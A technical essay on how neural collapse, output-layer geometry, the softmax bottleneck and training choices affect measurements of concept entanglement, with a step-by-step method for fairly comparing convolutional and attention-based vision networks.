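A ViT's residual stream ends at the output layer, where one last matrix turns it into a score for each class. These scores, called logits, are easy to record, and each has a known meaning. However, the correlation between logits depends on the output weights and the labels, and it can be high even when the hidden units are uncorrelated, so it doesn't measure how entangled the network's concepts are.

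### From hidden units to logits

Let *h* hold the activations of the last hidden layer. The logits are

$$z = Wh + b$$

where each row of *W* is the weight vector of one class and *b* is a fixed list of biases. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden units, the covariance matrix of the logits is

$$\text{Cov}(z) = W \Sigma W^T$$

Now suppose that the hidden units are uncorrelated and all have variance $\sigma^2$. Then Σ is $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix, and the correlation between the logits of classes *i* and *j* is

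$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sigma^2\, w_i \cdot w_j}{\sigma \|w_i\| \, \sigma \|w_j\|} = \cos(w_i, w_j)$$

For example, suppose two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If "husky" has the weights (1, 0) and "wolf" has (0.6, 0.8), their logits are $h_1$ and $0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$. The cosine between the weight vectors is 0.6, so the logits have a correlation of 0.6. Conversely, if the two units had a correlation of 0.8, classes with the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) would have uncorrelated logits.

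Correlated logits don't require mixed units. Suppose a network has one clean unit each for wheels, side windows and cargo beds. If the "car" logit adds up wheels and windows and the "truck" logit adds up wheels and cargo beds, their weight vectors have a cosine of 0.5. The logits then rise together because cars and trucks both have wheels, which is probably desirable.

There is also a trap in measuring the correlation. The softmax ignores any amount added equally to all the logits, so part of their correlation may have no effect on the predictions. If the logits are independent with variance 1, and each image also adds a random amount with variance 1 to all of them, the correlation between any two is 0.5, but every probability is the same as before. Subtracting each image's mean logit removes this component. (With *K* classes, it also gives independent logits a slight negative correlation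 of −1/(*K* − 1).)

### What one correct label does to the last layers

Image classifiers usually learn from photos with one correct label each. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label, and its gradient with respect to the logit of class *j* is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - y_j$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If a photo of a husky gets probabilities of 0.70 for "husky", 0.29 for "wolf" and 0.01 for "teapot", training raises the husky logit and pushes "wolf" down 29 times as hard as "teapot". The loss gives no credit for a wolf being a better guess than a teapot, and most of the pressure falls on the classes that the network finds hardest to tell apart.

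Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined what happens when training continues long after a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly. They trained 480 networks on seven image datasets and found a pattern they called neural collapse. The activation vectors of all training images in a class converge to the class mean. Once the overall mean is subtracted, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and each class's weight vector points in the same direction as its mean. The network then assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

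The angle follows from a short calculation. If *K* vectors of length 1 add up to zero and every pair has the same cosine *c*, the squared length of their sum is

$$0 = K + K(K-1)\,c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

The means of three classes form a triangle, and the cosine between any two of them is −0.5. With 1,000 classes, the cosine is −0.001, so the class means are almost at right angles.

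In a fully collapsed network, the logits carry the same information as the labels. An image of class *k* gives a high logit for *k* and the same low logit for every other class. If the *K* classes are equally common, the correlation between any two logits is −1/(*K* − 1), whether the network mixes positions with attention or convolution.

The hidden units are much more strongly correlated. The class means vary equally along *K* − 1 directions, so the layer's participation ratio is *K* − 1 regardless of its number of units. With ten classes, the ratio is 9. If the units have equal variance, the formula from the section on unit correlation gives a root-mean-square correlation of 0.33, whether the layer has 768 units or 2,048. A last hidden layer can therefore separate ten classes perfectly and still have strongly correlated units.

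Collapse also removes concepts. If all photos of cars have the same activation vector, the layer can no longer represent whether a car is green. It can represent wheels only to the extent that the class determines them, so it would lose a bicycle in the background of a dog photo. SemanticLens scored units in this layer, which the labels shape most directly.

Some of the evidence for collapse is weaker than it looks. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that the *average* cosine is −1/(*K* − 1) for any *K* vectors of equal length that add up to zero. For example, if four classes lie in a plane as two opposite pairs at right angles, the cosines are −1 within a pair and 0 otherwise. Their average is −1/3, the same as in a perfectly even arrangement of four classes. Telling the two arrangements apart requires measuring how much the cosines vary, as Papyan and colleagues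 did. Abrahao withdrew some of his earlier claims for this reason.

### Neural collapse in transformers

All 480 of the original networks were CNNs. In theory, transformers should behave similarly. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proved that the best solutions for both architectures are approximately collapsed if training penalises large weights, and that they get closer to full collapse as depth increases.

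The reason is that depth makes it cheap to move activations around. To turn the number 1 into $e^a$, a residual network with *L* blocks can multiply by about $1 + a/L$ in each block. Each block needs a weight of only *a*/*L*, and the squared weights add up to

$$L \left(\frac{a}{L}\right)^2 = \frac{a^2}{L}$$

which goes to zero as *L* grows. A very deep network can therefore move every image to almost any position at hardly any cost in weights. What remains is the cost of the last layer, which is lowest when the classes are collapsed. The construction for transformers needs little from attention. As depth grows, the attention scores become nearly uniform, and the embedding and first block do the work of keeping different inputs apart.

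The theorem describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach. For blocks with the usual two-layer MLP, it also requires the weight penalty to shrink as the network gets deeper. Súkeník and colleagues trained small ResNets and transformers with up to 34 blocks, and collapse generally became stronger with depth in both.

Results from other ViTs are mixed. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), a small ViT trained on handwritten digits came close to full collapse, with a measure of within-class variation that levelled off at about 0.02 (full collapse would give 0). Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, found values of 0.55, 0.51 and 0.47 for the small, base and large ViTs on ImageNet. He describes the last layers of ViT-Base as moving rapidly towards a collapsed state, but 0.51 is still far from collapse.

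ResNets don't always collapse either. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), which used a ResNet-50 and the language model BERT, reports that collapse may not occur under standard training. One likely reason for such disagreements is the training algorithm. Adam and AdamW differ mainly in how they apply weight decay. Adam adds it to the gradient before scaling each weight's update, while AdamW shrinks the weights separately. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Adam, AdamW and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in more than 3,900 training runs, nearly all on small CNNs. In one typical setting, within-class variation ended at 0.05 with SGD, 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW.

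Zhao and colleagues also proved that under a simplified version of AdamW, the class weight vectors don't converge to a sum of zero, which full collapse requires. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet showed the same difference between Adam and AdamW. Their preliminary tests on small ViTs were less clear; as weight decay increased, the alignment between weights and class means first improved and then worsened.

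Researchers usually train ViTs with AdamW and the older ResNets with SGD. If a ResNet's last layer is more collapsed than a ViT's, the optimizer alone could explain the difference.

### When there are more classes than dimensions

Arranging *K* class means evenly requires *K* − 1 dimensions. ImageNet's 1,000 classes therefore fit in the 2,048 dimensions of ResNet-50's last hidden layer but not in the 768 of ViT-Base, which forces some overlap in the ViT.

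The Welch bound gives the answer. For *n* vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions, with *n* larger than *d*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, state it as

$$\max_{i \neq j} |\cos(w_i, w_j)| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

With *n* = 1,000 and *d* = 768, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{232}{768 \times 999}} \approx 0.017$$

At least one pair of classes must have a cosine of this size, positive or negative, which is well below the average of 0.029 for random directions. The true minimum may be somewhat higher, because only special arrangements reach the bound, and they don't exist for every combination of *n* and *d*.

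The bound also counts negative cosines, which are harmless when only one class is correct. A ViT-Base could avoid positive cosines by giving each of 232 pairs of classes a shared axis, with the two classes pointing in opposite directions, and giving each of the other 536 classes its own axis.

The table applies the bound to other networks with 1,000 classes.

| Network | Mixing of positions | Width before the output | Smallest possible maximum overlap |
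|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | Attention | 384 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-18 | Convolution | 512 | 0.031 |
| ViT-Base | Attention | 768 | 0.017 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Convolution | 768 | 0.017 |
| ViT-Large | Attention | 1,024 | None |
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 2,048 | None |

The forced overlap depends only on width. ResNet-18 has more of it than ViT-Base, and ViT-Large has none. Real networks don't seem to come close enough to these limits for them to matter much. Krishna Kumar also measured how far the classes were from the even arrangement. ViT-Large, the only one of the three ViTs wide enough for that arrangement, was the furthest from it, with a score of 4.2 compared with 3.4 for ViT-Small and 1.7 for ViT-Base.

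Crowding has a clearer effect when it is severe. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on 100 classes with its last hidden layer narrowed to ten units, where the Welch bound is 0.30. The representations of the images in each class still collapsed to their mean, but the classes could no longer all be equally far apart. In such networks, similar classes such as cats and dogs often got closer weight vectors than dissimilar ones such as cats and trucks. Forcing a different assignment of classes to weight vectors made the models perform worse, so some of the correlation between logits in a crowded output layer is useful.

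### Concepts in the layers before the output

Intermediate concepts don't have labels that make them compete. A photo has one correct class, but it can show wheels, windows, a road and the colour green all at once, and several classes can use each of these. Some of the correlation between these concepts comes from the photos themselves, as in the earlier example of cars and wheels.

The same amount of overlap causes more interference when many concepts are present at once. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. If at most *k* other concepts are present, each with a strength between −1 and 1, they can change a reading by at most *k*μ. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives this limit. For a single class and a cosine of 0.017, the change is negligible. But suppose a 768-dimensional layer stores 32,000 concepts, the size of the dictionary that Fel and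 colleagues used for DINOv2. The Welch bound is then 0.036, and 40 concepts could in the worst case add 1.4 to the reading of an absent concept. Typical interference would be closer to the 0.23 calculated earlier for random directions, which is still far more than in the output layer.

Concepts change with depth in broadly the same way in both architectures. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes how people labelled 6,600 SAE entries from every layer of three ViTs (CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained on image labels). Early layers had many entries for colours and lines, while later ones had more for objects and their parts. An entry in the sixth layer, for example, responded to the foreheads of many different animals. The study found curve detectors in an early layer, each tuned to one orientation, much like those in InceptionV1.

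Some early concepts depended on the architecture. One entry in the first layer detected L-shaped corners when they lined up with the patch grid, but not when they were split between patches. A CNN that slides its filters across the image in small steps has no such coarse grid. The ViTs also had entries for particular rows, columns or patches, and these entries became more diffuse in later layers.

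People found entries from the early and late layers easier to interpret than entries from the middle layers. The middle-layer entries included things like the space between two objects. The paper describes ViTs as more polysemantic than CNNs, but it bases this on earlier work and didn't examine a CNN itself.

It is hard to say which intermediate layers of two networks correspond. Raghu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each layer using ten images per ImageNet class. After pretraining on 300 million images, classifiers on the intermediate layers were much more accurate for the larger ViTs than for the ResNets. Pretraining the larger ViTs only on ImageNet instead lowered accuracy in their middle layers by up to 30 percentage points.

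Even in two ViTs, layers with the same number can be at very different stages of classification. Krishna Kumar's probes identified the class from the eighth layer with 60% accuracy in ViT-Base, which has 12 layers, but with only 29% in ViT-Large, which has 24. Matching layers by relative depth or by probe accuracy would be fairer than matching them by number, but these two methods can select different layers.

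### Reading the output from a class token or an average

A standard ViT computes its logits from the extra classification token, whereas a ResNet averages its last layer over all positions. With *P* positions, averaging gives

$$W\left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} h_p\right) + b = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left(W h_p + b\right)$$

so the network's logits are the average of the logits that each position would produce alone. Training therefore sends the same correction to every position, including those that show only background. In a ViT with a class token, the loss affects the other tokens only through what the class token takes from them by attention.

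Raghu and colleagues trained some ViTs with a class token and others with average pooling, which ResNet-50 also uses. In the late layers of the class-token ViTs, individual patch tokens predicted the class poorly. With average pooling, they predicted it well, and one token was about as accurate as all of them pooled together. Average pooling also made late tokens resemble their own image patches less. ViTs therefore keep local information in late layers partly because of how they produce their output, but this can look like an effect of attention when they are compared with ResNets.

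The class token is also a poor place to look for early concepts. Raghu and colleagues found that in the first half of the network, the skip connections mostly carry the class token forward unchanged, while the blocks change the patch tokens more. In the second half, the pattern reverses.

Averaging may also affect superposition. If a concept has an independent 1% chance of appearing at each of ResNet-50's 49 final positions, it has a 39% chance of appearing in at least one of them, and therefore in the average. The true figure would be lower because real positions are not independent. In the toy models, concepts that were present this often were less likely to share dimensions. Reading the output from an average could therefore reduce superposition in the last layer, but nobody seems to have tested this by changing only the readout.

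### The softmax bottleneck in language models

A language model's output layer computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and there are usually far more tokens than dimensions in the model's hidden vectors. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions. A matrix of its logits, with one row for each context, has rank at most 768 because it is the product of a matrix of hidden vectors and the output matrix. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck.

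If the final hidden vector has too few dimensions, a model cannot produce some next-token distributions. Suppose a model has two dimensions and four tokens, with the output vectors (1, 0) for "east", (0, 1) for "north", (−1, 0) for "west" and (0, −1) for "south". The hidden vector (*x*, *y*) gives them the logits *x*, *y*, −*x* and −*y*. In some context, the next token might be "north" or "south" with equal probability, and never "east" or "west". Equal logits for "north" and "south" require *y* = 0, so both logits are 0. But either *x* or −*x* is at least 0, so "east" or "west" is at least as likely as "north". A third dimension that separated "north" and "south" from "east" and "west" would solve the problem.

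The same model can still make any one token almost certain by producing a long hidden vector in that token's direction. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough to do this with a vocabulary of any size. They argue that the bottleneck does more harm during training, because the error signal for all the tokens must pass back through the same narrow layer. In five families of language models, that layer removed 95–99% of the signal's magnitude.

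One experiment isolated the effect of the output matrix's rank by using eight models with the same transformer layers and limiting the rank to values from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss about 16 times faster than the lowest-rank model did. The bottleneck comes from the output layer, so a convolutional language model with the same width and vocabulary would have it too.

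The Welch bound for GPT-2's dimensions is 0.036, only about twice the bound for ImageNet classes in ViT-Base. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that such overlap explains part of why larger models perform better. When a layer holds many more vectors than it has dimensions, their squared overlaps are inversely proportional to its width. Four families of open language models matched this prediction.

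Neural collapse isn't expected in language models, because the same context can have many correct continuations. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists noise-free labels and training past zero error among the conditions for collapse. Abrahao took hidden vectors from just before the last layer of 14 language models and grouped them by the next token. In all but one model, 79–91% of the variance was between contexts with the same next token. He argues that this variation stores information about the context and is not the result of incomplete collapse.

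In *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), Zur and colleagues use overlap at the output to explain subliminal learning, in which a model that prefers owls writes lists of numbers and a second model trained on those lists comes to prefer owls too. They propose that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers. Conversely, telling a model that it loved one of those numbers made it more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Zur and colleagues suggest the softmax bottleneck as the cause. However, a prompt passes through every hidden layer before it affects the logits, so the link between the owl and the number could also arise earlier in the network.

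## Running a comparison that isolates attention

Published comparisons of CNNs and ViTs usually change several things at once. If one network seems more entangled, the reason could be its activation function, its width, its optimizer or its training images. To isolate attention, one has to train new networks that differ only in how they mix positions. The procedure has five steps, which also work as a checklist for judging a published comparison:

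1. Choose one kind of entanglement, and write down the units, the measure and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Train a convolutional network and an attention network with the same data, objective, width, depth, activation function and normalisation, and check that they reach similar accuracy.
3. Read the same kind of unit at the same depth in both.
4. Repeat the measurement on shuffled activations, rotated activations and untrained copies of the networks.
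5. Train several pairs from different random seeds, and count each pair as one observation.

### One hypothesis at a time

"Attention disentangles concepts" is too vague to test, because attention could reduce one of the three kinds of entanglement while increasing another. A testable version is that the MLP hidden units in a network's third stage have a lower average polysemanticity score with attention than with convolution. It helps to commit to one such claim before looking at any results, because three measures and 12 layers give 36 possible comparisons, and about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if attention made no difference.

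| Kind of entanglement | What to read | Measure | Most important control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit correlation | MLP hidden units, after the nonlinearity | Mean absolute correlation | Shuffled images |
| Polysemanticity | The same units | SemanticLens score | Random rotation |
| Superposition | The whole layer | Cosines between SAE directions | Untrained network |

### Swapping convolution and attention in one design

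A convenient starting point is MetaFormer, a design that keeps the transformer block but leaves open how it mixes positions. If *X* holds the vectors for all positions, each block computes

$$X' = X + \text{Mixer}(\text{Norm}(X)), \qquad X'' = X' + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(X'))$$

where the mixer can be any operation that passes information between positions. Yu, Si and colleagues (2022), in *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision*, used convolution as the mixer in one network, ConvFormer, and added attention in another, CAFormer. The smallest versions both have 18 blocks in four stages, with the same widths and the same activation function. ConvFormer reaches 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet with 27 million parameters, and CAFormer reaches 83.6% with 26 million.

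ConvFormer and CAFormer are a much closer match than a ResNet-50 and a ViT-Base, but not a perfect one. CAFormer uses attention only in its last two stages, which contain 12 of the 18 blocks. Yu and colleagues also trained the networks with different optimizers, AdamW for ConvFormer and LAMB for CAFormer, because CAFormer did slightly worse with AdamW at their batch size. Unlike attention, ConvFormer's mixer has its own activation function and temporarily doubles the number of channels. A stricter comparison would use one optimizer for both networks and remove the extra activation function, even if this reduced accuracy somewhat.

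Geng and colleagues named the activation function and attention as two possible reasons why ResNets and ViTs encode concepts differently. Yu and colleagues trained the four networks needed to separate the two, pairing both ConvFormer and CAFormer with ReLU and with GELU. With ReLU, ConvFormer reached 82.1% accuracy and CAFormer 82.9%. With GELU, they reached 82.7% and 83.4%. But Yu and colleagues measured only how well the networks performed, not how entangled their units were.

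"MetaFormer Baselines for Vision" also includes a useful third network, IdentityFormer. It has no mixer, so positions exchange information only where the network shrinks the image between stages. The largest version still reaches 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet, and adding a mixer with fixed random weights in the last two stages raises this to 81.4%. If the convolutional and attention networks had similar entanglement scores, IdentityFormer could show whether mixing positions affects those scores at all.

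*Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2022) tested five mixers in one network design. With about 30 million parameters, depthwise convolution reached 82.2% accuracy, attention within local windows 82.3% and a form of global attention 82.1%. These networks would be good for measuring entanglement, but the study examined other properties, such as how much of the image affects a unit and whether predictions change when the image shifts. Here too, the networks differed in more than the mixer. The convolutional networks trained with batches four times as large, because this suited them better, and the number of blocks and channels varied with the mixer.

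The choice of mixers also helps separate the effects of attention's reach from those of its image-dependent weights. Depthwise convolution and windowed attention are both local, so a difference between them would suggest that the weights are responsible. Another of the five mixers, a "dynamic" convolution, uses the image to compute both its weights and the positions it reads. If units in the network with this mixer resembled those in the attention networks, image-dependent weights would probably be the cause, and attention would be just one way to get them.

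A shared block design can favor one type of mixer. When Hu and colleagues moved the mixers of their 50-million-parameter networks into ConvNeXt's block, global attention fell from 83.2% to 78.6%, while depthwise convolution rose slightly, from 83.1% to 83.2%. Using only ConvNeXt's block would therefore compare a good convolutional network with a poor attention network. Repeating the experiment in both types of block would show whether the result depends on the block.

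Two networks trained for the same time rarely end up equally accurate. Stopping the more accurate one early matches their accuracy but gives it less training, and in the automated study of 835 networks, units became less interpretable as training raised accuracy. It seems best to report the measurements both at equal training time and at equal accuracy.

### Training can matter more than architecture

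Training can greatly affect interpretability even when every network uses attention. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, two ViTs trained on labels were more interpretable than four foundation models, which learn from very large datasets so people can reuse them for many tasks. The researchers trained an SAE on the last layer of each network and selected the entries that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of 559 images. Participants saw examples of what activated an entry, then tried to describe it or click on it in a new image.

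The base-sized ViT trained on labels had a median score of 86 on the clicking task, where 50 is chance and 100 is the maximum. The four foundation models were the same size and scored 79.7 (CLIP), 79.6 (DINOv3), 71.4 (SigLIP) and 71.0 (DINOv2). They also scored lower on how well people's descriptions fitted the images and how much different people agreed.

Training therefore changed the score by up to 15 points with attention held fixed. The networks differed in both training data and objective, so the study can't separate their effects. Size mattered too, since the smaller ViT trained on labels scored 80.3, about six points below the larger one.

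People found entries easier to locate when they were active in small regions of the image. Across the six networks, the correlation between locality and the clicking score was 0.91. If attention spreads an entry's activity over more of the image than convolution does, people may find the entry harder to locate even if it still represents only one concept.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared architecture and training more broadly in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They extracted 50 "dimensions" from each of 162 networks. Each dimension gives some images a high value and others a low value. They measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in other networks, which they call its universality. People could find no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones.

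Among 64 networks trained on the same ImageNet labels, including 34 CNNs and 21 transformers, architecture explained an estimated 7% of the variance in universality. This was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval runs from −2% to 29%, so architecture could still have a sizeable effect. The reported *p*-value is 0.33 after correction for multiple comparisons and would be about 0.07 without it. Among 23 ResNet-50s that differed only in the task they learned, the type of task explained 60% of the variance.

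This evidence is also indirect. Like CKA, Mahner and colleagues' method starts from the similarities between images, so it can't detect polysemantic units. They note that it also can't recover concepts in superposition.

According to *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026), Conwell and colleagues found in 2024 that CNNs and ViTs predict activity in the human visual system about equally well when their training is matched, and that the training objective and images matter more than architecture. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) controls for training images by using only networks trained on ImageNet. This is a sensible minimum for anyone who can't train new networks, but width, activation function and optimizer can still differ.

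Details of training can matter too, as the earlier results on sparsity penalties and on AdamW showed.

### The same units at the same depth

In matched networks, the fifth block of the third stage in one corresponds to the same block in the other. Both blocks have an MLP of the same width, with hidden units that have a privileged basis.

Choosing layers is harder when the networks have different designs. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) uses the last hidden layer, taking the pooled features of each CNN and the average of each ViT's patch tokens. This makes the two readouts more alike and suits measures that compare whole layers. It is less suitable for measuring polysemanticity, because it still compares a ResNet's channels with coordinates of a ViT's residual stream.

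Depth alone can easily produce a difference in polysemanticity. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) scored every channel in two successive stages of one network. The median channel in the later stage was more polysemantic than three quarters of the channels in the earlier one. Comparing a CNN's last stage with a ViT's middle blocks could therefore make the CNN look more polysemantic even if attention had no effect.

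Training also affects which depths are easiest to interpret. In the human study of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues found that a layer's depth correlated strongly with its interpretability in the CLIP ResNet and the CLIP ViT, but much more weakly in the same architectures trained only on ImageNet. Measuring every block and plotting the results against depth is therefore safer, even if the hypothesis concerns only one stage.

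### Shuffles, rotations and untrained networks

Shuffling gives the score that a measure would produce by chance. For unit correlation, this means reordering the images separately for each unit. For polysemanticity, replacing each unit's top images with random images gives the score of a unit with no preference. These chance scores may differ between networks, particularly if the method crops images differently for each network.

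Random rotations test whether concepts align with individual units. The test multiplies a layer's activations by a random rotation matrix and scores the new axes as if they were units. The rotation preserves the angles between concept directions, so it doesn't change superposition, but it destroys any alignment between concepts and units. If the real units are no less polysemantic than the rotated axes, the layer isn't separating concepts by unit. The rotated axes can take negative values even if the original units can't, so the comparison is fairer when both are scored using only the images with the highest values.

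Untrained networks are especially important when the measure uses SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each SAE entry from examples, then used it to judge whether marked words in other text activated the entry. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped. Scores approached chance only when every occurrence of a word received fresh random noise as its input.

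An SAE can thus produce entries that look interpretable even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already consists of many sparse features and that a random network largely preserves them. The same could well happen with images, since an untrained CNN or ViT still passes on information about colours and edges.

However, most entries in the random networks responded to only one or a few distinct words at every depth, while entries in the trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. A comparable test for images would measure how well the raw pixels of an entry's patch predict its activity.

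The SAE also needs a baseline. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a language model in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, keeping each direction within a cosine of at least 0.8 of its random starting point. For one common type of SAE, these restricted versions had an interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. If directions can move so little and still score this well, the cosines between different directions may partly reflect their random starting points.

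Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known concept directions in 100 dimensions. When some concepts were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them for the most common concepts. Good reconstruction in both a CNN and a ViT therefore doesn't guarantee that either SAE has found the right directions.

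Human studies need a baseline too. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* repeated part of the nine-network study, in which people had chosen correctly 83% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 80% for a ViT. The repeat replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's range. People should then have been guessing, but they still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for the ResNet and 53.6% for the ViT, probably because the weakly activating images helped them rule out one answer.

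Subtracting these baselines reverses the ranking and puts the ViT about three points ahead. But the ResNet had less room to improve on its baseline. People gained 23 of a possible 40 points for the ResNet and about 26 of a possible 46 for the ViT, or roughly 57% in both cases. The correction removes the ResNet's apparent advantage but isn't good evidence that the ViT is better.

### An invented two-by-two example

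The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains four kinds of network, combining either convolution or attention with either ReLU or GELU, and uses five random seeds for each. The table shows the average polysemanticity of the MLP hidden units, measured with the score of Dreyer and colleagues.

| Mixing of positions | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.42 |

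Attention raises the score by 0.02 with either activation function, and GELU raises it by 0.10 with either mixer. If researchers compared only the convolutional network with ReLU and the attention network with GELU, much as in the usual comparison between a ResNet and a ViT, they would find a difference of 0.12. They might attribute all of it to attention, although 0.10 of it comes from the activation function.

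To find out whether the 0.02 could be chance, the researcher subtracts the convolutional score from the attention score for each seed, averaging over the two activation functions. This gives five paired differences with a mean of 0.02. If their standard deviation is 0.03, the 95% interval is

$$0.02 \pm 2.776 \times \frac{0.03}{\sqrt{5}} = 0.02 \pm 0.037$$

or −0.017 to 0.057. (The factor of 2.776 comes from the *t* distribution for five observations.) The experiment therefore shows no effect of attention. It doesn't show that there is none, because the interval includes values more than half as large as the effect of GELU. If the researcher had decided in advance that differences below 0.06 were too small to matter, the result would support the claim that attention makes no important difference.

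For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.02, the researcher would need about 20 seeds, or 80 networks in all. The observations should be seeds rather than units, because all the units in a network share one training run. Suppose the researcher trained only one pair of networks and treated their units as the observations. With 3,000 units per network and a standard deviation of 0.2 between units, a difference of 0.02 would be almost four standard errors from zero. This calculation ignores the variation between seeds, so a chance result from one run could look like an effect of attention.

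### Which way each fault pushes the result

Most faults favour one side, so a reader can often tell whether they would strengthen or weaken a paper's conclusion.

| Fault | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Comparing a ViT's residual stream with a CNN's channels | The ViT looks more polysemantic |
| Comparing a ViT without a final ReLU with a ResNet that has one | The ViT probably looks more polysemantic |
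| Cropping images more loosely for the ViT | The ViT's units look less clear |
| Comparing a foundation-model ViT with a CNN trained on labels | The ViT probably looks less interpretable |
| Reading the CNN at a later stage than the ViT | The CNN looks more polysemantic |
| Using InceptionV1 to represent all CNNs | The CNN looks more polysemantic in late layers |
| Dividing the participation ratio by width | The wider network, usually the CNN, looks more correlated |
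| Comparing SAE cosines without correcting for width | The narrower network, usually the ViT, looks more superposed |
| Recording the correlations of dead units as 0 | The network with more dead units looks less correlated |
| Using too few images | Both networks look more correlated than they are |
| Making the SAE too sparse | The network with more concepts per position gains more false overlap |
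| Treating units as independent observations | Chance differences in either direction look significant |

Faults that bias a comparison in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, a study that compared the residual stream of a ViT with the late layers of InceptionV1 would make both networks look more polysemantic than necessary, and could find no difference between them even if attention had a real effect.
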